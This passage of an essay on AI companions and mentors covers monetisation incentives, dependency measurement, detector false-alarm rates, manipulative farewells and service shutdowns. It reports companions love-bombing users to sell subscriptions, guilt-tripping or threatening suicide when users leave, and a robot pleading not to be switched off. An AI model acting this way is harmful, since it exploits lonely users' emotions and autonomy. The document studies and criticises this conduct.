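Knox and colleagues note that the designers of XiaoIce, a popular Chinese companion, explicitly optimised it for engagement. How much a provider gains from longer conversations depends on how it charges. If each message costs half a cent to answer, a subscriber who pays $10 a month becomes unprofitable after 2,000 messages, so the provider profits most from subscribers who rarely write. If the provider instead earns one cent in advertising per message, it makes half a cent of profit on each one. A subscription removes the direct reward for long conversations, but the provider still gains from a user who feels unable to cancel.

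**Paid upgrades to intimacy.** By early 2023, Replika's free version offered friendship, and users had to subscribe to make the character a romantic partner. An adult who knows the price and wants a romance can reasonably buy one, but it becomes a problem when the character itself promotes the subscription. Some reviewers complained that Replika's seduction looked like marketing. Knox and colleagues cite a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which alleges that Replika was "love bombing" new users with declarations of love and need. Psychologists may not make uninvited sales approaches in person to people whose circumstances leave them open to undue influence. A user who has just confided that nobody has ever loved her is vulnerable in this way, and the character would exploit that vulnerability by promoting the premium plan to her.

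**Advertising.** If a manufacturer pays a chatbot company to have its chatbot recommend a mattress to someone who cannot sleep, the company is taking a referral fee. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026 and said they would not influence its answers. Keeping advertisements visibly separate from the answers is better than having a trusted persona deliver them, but the company still has an incentive to keep people talking. Utah's limits on chatbot advertising apply only to chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide mental health therapy. They might not cover a companion sold as a friend, even if its users confide in it just as much.

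**Reuse of confidences.** Psychologists must explain the foreseeable uses of what clients tell them, and they may not discuss clients in lectures or writing unless they disguise them, have their consent or have legal authority. When a user tells an AI about her divorce, remembering it so that she need not explain it again serves her. Training the next model on it serves the provider and perhaps other users, while using it to choose advertisements mainly serves the provider and the advertisers. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements from that December, excluding topics such as health, religion and sexual orientation. The exclusions help, but loneliness after a divorce may not count as a health topic, and many companies would like to advertise to lonely people.

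These examples show what providers can sell, but not how much of their revenue comes from each source or how often each source harms users. Most of the relevant records are available only to the companies.

### A companion that says it is lonely

A therapist who tells a client about her own loneliness may at least be telling the truth, whereas an AI persona's loneliness is scripted or generated. An ordinary AI companion runs only when a message arrives or the software prompts it, so nobody is waiting for the user between conversations. Saying it is lonely therefore relieves no helper and affects only the user.

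Knox and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to decide whether to switch off a small robot called Nao. Those whose robot fearfully objected left it on more often than those whose robot did not, and many gave compassion as a reason. Replika users have also reported feeling obliged to look after needs that their companion had stated or that they imagined it had. One said his companion had told him several times that it preferred he date nobody else. Knox and colleagues predict that such demands could lead people to see less of their friends, feel guilty and spend money on a need that may not exist. The robot experiment supports the idea that pleas can lead people to act protectively, but it was far too short to test those predictions.

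They recommend that companions should by default avoid expressing vulnerability, fear or suffering, and should offer reassurance such as "I don't experience distress when offline." They allow exceptions for an AI pet that people want to care for, if the benefit clearly outweighs the harm, and for a system that its designers sincerely believe deserves moral protection. A company that earns more when its users feel protective has a conflict of interest in deciding whether the second exception applies.

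The default should leave room for fiction. Someone who asks for a story about a melancholy lighthouse keeper expects him to be lonely. The keeper becomes a problem when he asks the user to skip dinner with her sister, buy him something or stay up later, because she would then be changing her real life to meet a fictional character's needs. If the user wrote the character that way herself, the provider is less responsible, but the model should still not pressure her to skip the dinner.

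### Whether every paid helper has the same conflict

Providers can object that human helpers have the same conflict. A therapist who charges by the hour loses income when a client recovers, and a coach whose client becomes confident has to find a new one. If society accepts this conflict in people, it seems unfair to condemn it in software.

Helpers do have an incentive to keep clients longer than necessary, and the professions have rules because of it. Psychologists must end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it. Under the ICF guidance, coaches should regularly review with the client whether coaching is still worthwhile, and withdraw if it is not. These rules are hard to enforce, and some helpers surely keep clients too long.

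The incentive to keep clients is also weaker for many human helpers than it first appears. A therapist can see only so many people a week, so if she has a waiting list, she can quickly replace a client who recovers and loses almost nothing by letting him go. An AI provider can serve a new user without losing an old one, so every departure costs it money. A greedy therapist also has to work on one client at a time, whereas a provider can test two versions of a companion on a million people and keep the one that fewer of them leave, which can make users dependent without anyone deciding to do so.

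The comparison is less useful for companions because a friendship, unlike treatment, is not supposed to end when the person recovers. Someone who pays $10 a month for conversations she enjoys is not being exploited, any more than someone who pays to sing in a choir. But if the provider's own tests showed that a feature left users lonelier and more likely to renew, keeping the feature would exploit them, even if they enjoyed the conversations.

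## Dependency and how to measure it

A provider needs some way to measure whether a feature leaves its users lonelier or less able to cope on their own. Some lawmakers also want providers to prevent emotional dependence, and nobody can enforce such a rule without a way to measure it. In the broadest sense, dependency means finding it hard to manage without a helper. It can be harmless, as when a patient depends on a nurse for a week after an operation. Researchers studying AI dependency have used the word for anything from heavy use to a loss of control, so two studies of "dependency" may have measured quite different things.

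### Use, attachment, reliance, overreliance and harm

Frequent use is measured in hours and messages. Attachment is an emotional bond, which may show as affection, missing the companion, or distress when a service closes. Emotional reliance means turning to an AI system for comfort and help managing feelings. In a November 2026 study of companion users, Nguyen and colleagues call this emotional overreliance when it becomes compulsive, exclusive, or damaging to the person's autonomy. Relational harm, in their terms, is a bad outcome that arises within or through the relationship with the AI, such as lost confidence or withdrawal from friends.

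Overreliance is fairly easy to identify when people use AI to make factual decisions, because it shows when someone accepts a wrong answer. Comfort has no wrong answer in that sense, so Nguyen and colleagues look for a change in the quality of the reliance instead of setting a maximum amount. This is sensible, but cases near each dividing line remain hard to judge.

At the end of a four-week trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), people could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Some were probably just being polite, and it is hard to tell politeness from attachment in any one person. But people who had chatted all month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people who had chatted once, and those who said goodbye reported much more sadness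 when conversations ended.

A man in Nguyen and colleagues' sample told a chatbot called Tiffany about his unemployment and money troubles, and later came back to say that he had moved home and started a business. He relied on Tiffany when he was in trouble, but returning with good news looks more like attachment.

Relying exclusively on a chatbot is one of the marks of overreliance, but it is a better sign when the user is passing up people who are available. One woman who was afraid of losing her boyfriend told her chatbot she was sad to be confiding in an AI, because it felt as if she had nobody else. If she really had nobody else, the problem was her circumstances, and taking the chatbot away would have left her with less support.

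Another man told Replika that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him, and it asked his name. He said he was heartbroken and felt that it wasn't listening. Nguyen and colleagues count distress as relational harm only if the AI caused or intensified it, so someone has to judge how much the clumsy question added to the pain of the affair. He could also have been hurt this way without relying much on Replika, so the harm doesn't by itself show overreliance.

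Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence does not yet establish attachment in the full psychological sense or a distinct behavioural addiction.

### Independence as a goal of therapy and coaching

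The American Counseling Association's 1995 ethics code required counsellors to avoid fostering dependent relationships with clients. The 2014 code calls for them to promote healthy relationships instead. The International Coaching Federation (ICF) expects coaches to promote the client's autonomy. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches clients to test unhelpful thoughts and change habits, is designed to build independence. Therapists set homework so that clients can eventually act as their own therapists.

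Other therapies accept dependence for a time. John Bowlby, the psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, thought a therapist should serve as a secure base, much as a parent on the bench helps a toddler explore a playground more boldly. In dialectical behaviour therapy, which the psychologist Marsha Linehan developed for chronically suicidal people, clients can phone their therapist between sessions for help using the skills they are learning. A client who phones three times in her second week looks more dependent than one who never phones. But if by the sixth month she phones only after trying a skill herself, the calls have probably helped her become more independent.

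Dependence has a purpose in these therapies, and the therapist expects it to shrink. It doesn't always, and Hook and Devereux described idealising reactions that lasted for decades. A helper therefore needs to watch whether the client does more without them over time. The same check suits an AI mentor. If a man asks for help with every difficult email to his boss in March and writes most of them himself by June, his heavy use in March was not a bad sign. The check suits a companion less well, because friends do not aim to become unnecessary. A fairer test for a companion is whether it leaves room for other people in the user's life.

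### Self-report scales

Ala Yankouskaya, Raian Ali and colleagues published the LLM-D12, a 12-item scale of dependency on large language models, in 2025. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Six statements measure instrumental dependency, which is reliance on the system for tasks and decisions. One of these is "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy." The other six measure relational dependency, or reliance on the system as a social partner, with statements such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion."

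In *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026), Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues tested a Turkish translation of a dependency scale on 387 regular users. They dropped one statement, about using the system solely as a tool. Answers within each half of the scale were consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who agree with one statement also agree with the others, was 0.83 for the instrumental half and 0.88 for the relational half. Neither kind of dependency was associated with how much people enjoy hard thinking. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues suggest that users may be handing work over strategically rather than avoiding thought. That is possible, but the sample was young, recruitment favored well-educated people, and the lack of a correlation is weak evidence for any particular motive.

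Consistent answers do not show that a scale measures anything harmful. A widower who tells ChatGPT about his day, treats it as a companion and feels less alone would score high on relational dependency even if he saw his children more often than before. Only one of the six relational statements describes a reduced need to talk to other people, and another describes a benefit, that the system makes socialising more interesting. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) accepts that dependency in this sense does not imply dysfunction. It also criticises several rival scales for concentrating on compulsion and failing to separate practical from relational reliance. Questions about compulsion are needed, though, to detect a loss of control.

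A survey of older adults in Guangzhou illustrates why use and dependence need separate measures. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, people who used AI for company tended to be less lonely, but among those users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show whether dependence makes people lonely or lonely people become dependent.

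All of these scales rely on people to notice their own habits and admit them. Someone who hides how much they talk to a companion may also underreport it on a questionnaire.

### Usage logs

Logs show when and how long people chat without relying on their memory or honesty. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Average daily use was 5.3 minutes, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28. People who spent more time were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and scored higher on emotional dependence, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to longer chats rather than resulted from them.

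Duration is also a poor guide to purpose. Two hours of help with a tax return and two hours of reassurance about a break-up look the same in a log, and no provider's log includes what its users do on other services. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025), Smith, Bradbury and Karney cite a survey of 404 people in which problematic use accounted statistically for the link between longer sessions and loneliness. This suggests checking logs for signs of lost control, such as a user who sets a limit and overrides it every night, or deletes and reinstalls the app several times a month.

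### What Nguyen and colleagues found in transcripts

Chat transcripts show what people use a chatbot for, which usage logs do not. Nguyen and colleagues started with an earlier study of 303 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, 167 of whom had agreed to donate their chats. They excluded screenshot-only donations and 41 transcripts of pure role-play, which left 114 conversations from 110 adults. They used earlier research to list 14 behaviours related to overreliance and 35 kinds of relational harm. Three to five people coded each conversation, and a label counted only if a majority agreed on it.

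At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but in only 1,243 of the 12,726 user turns (9.8%). Five conversations accounted for 61% of those 1,243 turns. Relational harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

| Behaviour | Conversations, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 |
| Sharing details of one's private life | 35 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 22 |
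| Depending on it for comfort or closeness | 16 |
| Letting it judge one's feelings or important personal matters | 13 |
| Calling it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 5 |
| Feeling less need for other people | 5 |
| Returning compulsively despite trying to stop | 1 |

The 63.2% is not a rate of overreliance. The two most common behaviours are more or less what a companion app is for, and Nguyen and colleagues say that no single behaviour establishes overreliance. The behaviours closest to their definition of overreliance were rare. The categories behind the harm figure include dependency and attachment, so some of the overlap they found between overreliance and harm comes from counting similar things twice.

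Some of the harms are also debatable. One user told an AI companion that talking to it had made them realise how lonely they were. Nguyen and colleagues discuss this as a negative emotion linked to the AI, but a counsellor might think the client had learned something useful. Another user told her chatbot that she would hold it responsible if her break-up went badly. Her case is more worrying because she was handing over a decision that she would have to live with.

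Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could detect the behaviours. They scored each detector mainly by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged turns that really contain the behaviour) with recall (the share of real instances that the detector finds). Their standard was an F1 of at least 0.70 and an average of at least 0.80 across turns with and without the behaviour. Twelve of the 14 behaviours met it in at least one set-up. The models never detected compulsive return or a reduced need for other people, two of the clearest signs of overreliance, but there were only six examples of these in all. One detector scored a perfect 1.0, but on only seven examples from four conversations.

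This donated sample cannot show how common overreliance is, since people who share intimate chats may differ from those who refuse. It covers only English-speaking adults on two apps and misses any harm that users did not mention to the chatbot. It also cannot show whether overreliance caused the harms that appeared alongside overreliance in the chats. It is poor evidence of how reliance grows, because only 63 donors' files had usable dates and half of those histories covered a few hours or less.

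### Randomised trials

The 2025 trial by Fang and colleagues, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, was the first large attempt to separate cause from correlation. They randomly assigned people to chat by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. At average levels of use, people who used voice became slightly less dependent than those who typed, but the advantage faded with heavier use. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but every group used a chatbot, so the season or something else could explain the fall. The trial also used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

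Later trials filled some of these gaps. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared Replika with word games. Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship. A University of British Columbia trial compared a chatbot with a human stranger. It is described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), and 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* gives the size of the effect. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one conversation changes whom people want to confide in next. The newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), had people stop using AI. In the table, β is the effect estimated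 by regression, and its size is not comparable between trials.

| Trial | People and length | What the researchers randomised | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 28 days | Text or voice, and topic | Personal rather than open topics: loneliness β = 0.03, emotional dependence β = −0.06 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 21 days | Replika or word games, 10 minutes a day | No significant overall effect on social health or relationships |
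| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults, four weeks | Relationship-seeking style, emotional or political topics, and memory | Relationship-seeking style: sadness at parting up 6 points out of 100, no detectable effect on emotional or social health |
| UBC | 296 first-term students, two weeks | Texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing a one-sentence journal | Loneliness fell only among those texting a student, by about 9% |
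| Shi and colleagues | 944 adults, five minutes | Talking to a human stranger or an AI | 70.1% of the AI group would choose AI next time, against 45.5% of the human group |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users, two weeks | Giving up AI assistants for 14 days or for one day | Loneliness β = −0.10, and −0.16 two weeks after people resumed |

Kirk and colleagues come closest to showing dependency forming. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model to make it warmer or colder in measured steps. At first, people rated the warmer, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Over the same period, people grew sadder at the end of conversations. Across the trial, 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern also seen in addiction. For every 23 people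 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one more showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, one more in every 11 did.

These figures may overstate the risk a little. Sadness at parting rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so some of the "wanting" may have been ordinary regret that the study was ending. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm model rather than the warmest one, which suggests that warmer chatbots don't always create more dependency. Talking about emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points, compared with 2.7 for the relationship-seeking style. Memory had little effect on most outcomes.

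A trial's findings on dependency can change with the measure used. In Fang and colleagues' data, people assigned to personal topics ended up slightly less emotionally dependent than those assigned to open-ended ones. But when Shi and colleagues reanalysed the same trial, the share of the personal-topics group who would take personal issues to an AI had risen from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would take them to a human had fallen from 82.6% to 72.3%. Both shares barely changed among people who discussed non-personal topics. The two results can both be true, because people may come to prefer an AI for certain conversations without feeling distressed when it is absent. However, the reanalysis measured stated preferences, and nobody tracked whom people confided in afterwards.

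Zhao and colleagues found that AI can affect people's social lives even without an emotional bond. Most of their participants (84.4%) used AI most often for productivity. Those who gave it up for two weeks still saw more people in person, partly because they asked others for help with tasks they would have given to AI. The effect on loneliness was modest, and participants knew they were taking a break, which may have encouraged them to make an effort.

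None of these trials lasted longer than about a month, and most participants were ordinary adults who were not overreliant at the start. The evidence for longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that continued use for companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. But the study was not randomised, and only 439 of the original 1,182 users completed the second survey. People whose friendships were already fading might have kept using a companion and felt worse for reasons unrelated to the companion.

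### Teenagers' accounts

All the transcript donors were adults. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, September 2026) studied younger users. It collected 895,600 Reddit posts from 260 communities and narrowed them to 3,930 that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17. It then took 17,053 quotations from those posts and grouped the quotations into 53 topics.

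The posts described companions as a source of comfort, a place to explore identity and a way to rehearse relationships. They also described emotional dependence, companions replacing friends, and trouble at school. Users often felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. Reminding a teenager that "I am only an AI" may therefore do little to relieve their guilt about logging off.

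The study cannot show how many teenagers have these problems, partly because of how Namvarpour and colleagues chose the posts. Their search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress or social impairment, and they then had a language model prioritise quotations about dependence and difficulty stopping. A language model also estimated the posters' ages from clues such as mentions of exams and parents. In a test on 1,000 posts, it was correct for 95% of the posts it labelled as teenage, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. Nobody verified the posters' ages. The study is best used to decide what to ask teenagers about in a proper survey.

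### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a provider has 100,000 users, 3% of whom are overreliant, and builds an alarm to flag them. The alarm catches 80% of the overreliant users (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else (its false-alarm rate).

| | Overreliant | Not overreliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,400 | 4,850 | 7,250 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 92,150 | 92,750 |
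| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 7,250 flagged users, 4,850 are not overreliant, so about 67% of the flags are wrong. In general, if *p* is the share of users who are overreliant, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are wrong is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*].

Catching more of the overreliant users hardly reduces the share of flags that are wrong. Even at a sensitivity of 95%, it would be 63%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would lower it to 29%. Running the alarm only where overreliance is common would also lower it substantially. In a group of heavy users, 15% of whom were overreliant, 26% of the original alarm's flags would be wrong.

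Nguyen and colleagues' detectors have the same problem, because they were tested on sets in which one turn in five contained the behaviour. The detector for claims that the AI is uniquely understanding or irreplaceable had an F1 of 0.957. If its precision and recall were both at that level, it wrongly flagged about 1.1% of the other turns. In the full collection, only 16 of 12,726 turns contained such a claim. At the same rates, the detector would correctly flag about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 137 other turns, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. It might do better in practice, since half of the other turns in the test sets were deliberately difficult, but a high test score does not guarantee that most flags will be correct.

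Repeated checks add more errors. If the alarm ran every week and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 40% of users who were not overreliant at least once within ten weeks. In practice, it would tend to wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as those who write affectionately to everyone. Fewer people would then be wrongly flagged, but a second flag would also be weaker confirmation than it seems.

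A provider's response to a flag should depend on how much harm it would do if the flag were wrong. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify a drastic one. A flag that is wrong two times in three might reasonably prompt a companion to ask whether the user has talked to anyone else about a problem, but it would be a bad reason to lock the user out or contact their family.

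### A battery of measures

A provider or an outside researcher could combine the following measures. The direct questions about control are there because the LLM-D12 barely covers it.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-D12, every few months | Whether practical or relational dependency is growing | Whether the dependency does any harm |
| Direct questions about failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep and neglected work | Loss of control and its costs | People who do not notice or will not say |
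| Usage logs | Overridden limits and repeated returns after quitting | The purpose of the use, and use of other services |
| Transcript coding, with people checking the software's labels | Handing over decisions, and treating the AI as irreplaceable | Life outside the chat |
| A loneliness scale and a count of people seen each week | Whether human contact is shrinking | Why it is shrinking |
| A voluntary two-week break | How well someone manages without the system, and what replaces it | People who refuse the break, who may be the most dependent |
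| Random assignment of features to users | Whether a feature changes the average user | Severe effects on a small minority |

Nguyen and colleagues warn that monitoring for overreliance could become surveillance, and that companies could reuse the results to increase engagement. A list of users who find it hard to leave would also be useful for setting subscription prices, so the people who run these checks should keep individual results away from the sales and growth teams.

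Even the full battery needs the user's own account. If the divorced woman who writes to her assistant at midnight took part, the logs would show the late hours and the transcripts would show that she feels she has nobody else. Neither would show whether she has been turning down her sister's invitations or has not received any, but the assistant could ask her.

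## Availability, endings and abandonment

Counsellors and other human helpers keep limited hours, expect their work with a client to end, and have rules against abandoning the client when it does. An AI system is available at all hours, and its work with a user usually has no planned end, but its provider can change the system or shut it down overnight.

### When a counsellor must stop, and how

The American Counseling Association's 2026 draft code sets no session length or hours for calls in its rules on the counselling relationship, so counsellors and clients have to agree on these. Counsellors must explain at the start how the service will continue if they die or become unable to work. They can set this out in a professional will, a legal document on the care of their clients and records, and ask a colleague to look after the records.

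Counsellors must end the work once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs help, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by it. They may also end it if the client, or someone close to the client, puts them in danger, or if the client does not pay. They prepare the client beforehand and recommend other providers where necessary. They help arrange cover during holidays and illness.

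The American Counseling Association defines abandonment as an inappropriate or arbitrary ending that puts the client at risk. A client can therefore object to an ending without having been abandoned, for example when a counsellor who is moving abroad gives three months' notice and introduces a colleague. A counsellor who stops replying after a client's suicide attempt has abandoned that client. The therapists in Hook and Devereux's account who were frightened by a client's idealisation and broke off contact by email probably abandoned their clients too.

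A harsher rule requires counsellors who lack the competence to help a client to suggest alternatives, and to stop even if the client turns them all down. This is defensible, because unskilled treatment can do damage that the client can't notice. But it assumes that alternatives exist, and the long waits Grohol describes suggest that they often don't.

### Why a fixed end and limited hours might help

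Limited hours exist partly for the helper's sake, but they may also help the client. A week between sessions gives her time to try out what she discussed, and perhaps to find that she can get through a bad evening alone or with a friend.

A known end date can discourage people from putting off difficult subjects. Shortly before the First World War, Freud told a Russian patient whose analysis had stalled that it would end on a set date, and he reported that the patient's resistance then gave way. But the patient later needed more treatment, and in 1937 Freud conceded that such a deadline works only if the analyst times it well.

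David Shapiro and colleagues later tested the length of therapy more systematically, in a British trial published in 1994. They gave 117 people with depression either 8 or 16 sessions. The longer course did no better overall, although people with severe depression improved more with 16 sessions. The trial shows that a short course is enough for many people, but it doesn't show whether a deadline helps, because both groups had a fixed end.

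The case for limiting contact between sessions is based mostly on clinical reasoning. Even in dialectical behaviour therapy, which lets clients call their therapist between sessions, a client who has harmed herself normally can't make extra calls for the next 24 hours unless she needs help to stay alive. The rule gives her a reason to call before she harms herself, and keeps the therapist's attention from becoming a reward for self-harm.

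Software does not need sleep, so the only reasons for limiting availability that apply to AI are those that benefit the client. They suit an AI mentor, whose user also needs time away to try things. They suit a companion less well, because a good friend is available outside scheduled appointments.

### What companions say to a user who is leaving

People often say goodbye to chatbots. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined three sets of conversations and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of them. In very long conversations, the share could exceed half. These farewells give a company that wants to keep users talking a clear moment to try.

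To test how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, a team led from Harvard Business School had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. After four exchanges, it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people then judged 200 replies per app for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. They found none in the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness.

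Flourish is evidence that a companion can say goodbye decently. The audit does not prove that the other companies planned the clingy replies. Users probably wrote some of the characters, and the training text may be partly responsible, as with Bing. But any provider has little excuse for not knowing about such replies, because it can repeat this test on its own product in an afternoon.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested in experiments whether such replies work. In one, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and got one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

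| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
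| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline finding is that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times, but the baseline was close to zero, and the most effective reply gained only about 80 seconds. The participants had also just started using the chatbot. Someone who has talked to a companion for a year might stay much longer, or might have learned to ignore such messages.

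People stayed longer because they were curious or, in some cases, annoyed, not because they were enjoying the conversation. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, even when the chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm.

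Needy and coercive replies made people want to quit the app, which gives companies a reason to remove such replies. Hinting at one more thing did not have this effect. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. That seems slightly at odds with his own data, in which participants rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but were no more inclined to quit. Competition between apps is therefore unlikely to get rid of the tactic.

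Longer relationships can lead to more distressing incidents. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, published in September 2026, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who had dated an AI, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One told his companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another participant's AI boyfriend would block her after arguments, and she used up her free messages winning him back, so she had to pay for more. A third decided after an exam that she no longer needed her companion, but its farewell made her doubt whether to delete the app.

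In the most serious case, a woman tried to leave a companion that had become possessive, and it threatened to kill itself. A user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a book, so the company probably didn't plan the threat. But the company did offer her the character, and no one else could have added a safeguard. She said the threat left her scared to try an AI relationship again.

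The study is too small to show how common such scenes are, but Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully, which has no downside for users.

### When the provider ends the relationship

Providers end or alter many of these relationships themselves. In *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), Do, Yuan and colleagues collected 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026. In 20 of them the provider gave no adequate warning, and in 22 it gave no practical help, such as a way to export chats. Four of the cases show the range:

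| Service | What changed | What users got |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | Removed erotic role-play in February 2023 | No warning and no practical help |
| Soulmate | Closed in 2023 | About a week's notice, but no practical help |
| Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten | Its maker closed after a funding round collapsed | Notice, and software meant to keep its basic functions working |
| Pi | Its maker turned to business customers | Tools to export conversations |

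Participants in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) expected to mourn an AI companion more than any other technology, and second only to a pet. When the companion app Soulmate closed, Jaime Banks gathered accounts from 58 users, many of whom described the closure as a death. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, explains that the Soulmate users' responses depended on what they thought the companion was. Some thought it could move to another service and tried to "reincarnate" it there, while those who saw it as part of the app grieved for it.

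Do and colleagues measured distress more broadly by running software over 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from around the time of 19 of the events. Just after a typical event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts by about 11%. Loneliness rose more where the provider had offered no practical help. Advance notice made no clear difference at first, although an experiment by Kim and colleagues found that a warning before an AI interaction ended reduced feelings of loss.

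These figures are rough. The software classifies posts by their wording, so it may have counted some anger about a company "killing" a companion as despair. People who post in these forums are probably more attached to their companions than most users are, and many of the events were in the sample because they had caused an outcry. The uncertainty range for the estimate of suicidal expression also included a slight fall.

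In July 2026 a Chinese policy took effect against AI services "that lead to emotional dependence" (Sixth Tone, *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew companion apps (Stanciuc, *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, 2026). The policy imposed a sudden loss on people who were already dependent. One user cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend (ABC News, *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, 2026).

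On 12 October, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in the United States. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), cited a Reuters report that the company still had about 12 million monthly users and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The company expected to complete a sale in late November or early December, and continued to renew subscriptions in the meantime. If no viable buyer appeared, it might close. Users would be able to export their data, but the company did not promise that their characters would continue elsewhere. A week after the filing, it had not said who would get the users' chats, according to EshAlora (2026), in *You can't rent continuity*. A counsellor can use a professional will to name in advance who will receive client records.

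### What a good ending would require of an AI mentor

Suppose a newly promoted head teacher uses an AI mentor to prepare for difficult staff meetings. At the start, she and the mentor could agree to review the work in eight weeks and ask the counsellor's three questions: whether she still needs help, whether she is benefiting, and whether it is doing her any harm. If she has run her last four meetings without preparing for them in the chat, the mentor can point this out and suggest ending the mentoring. She should be free to set a new goal instead. The provider has to build the reminder for this review and accept that some users will leave because of it.

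When a user says goodbye, the AI mentor should say goodbye back, without asking a new question or hinting at something left unsaid. If she is leaving for good, it can offer a short summary of what she has worked out. The provider should not message her later to say that her mentor misses her.

Some evidence suggests that a clear ending helps. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, analysed about 800 Reddit posts and found more closure among people who had chosen to end an AI relationship than among those who had lost one. People who thought they could restore a changed companion often kept trying. One repeatedly loaded old conversations into a new system, watched the companion "glitch, and die again", and felt unable to stop. Those who chose to leave may have been readier to move on, so the posts cannot show that choosing caused the closure. Poonsiriwong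 and colleagues also designed companions that propose ending the relationship. Such a proposal suits a mentor whose user has met her goal, but from a companion it could feel like rejection.

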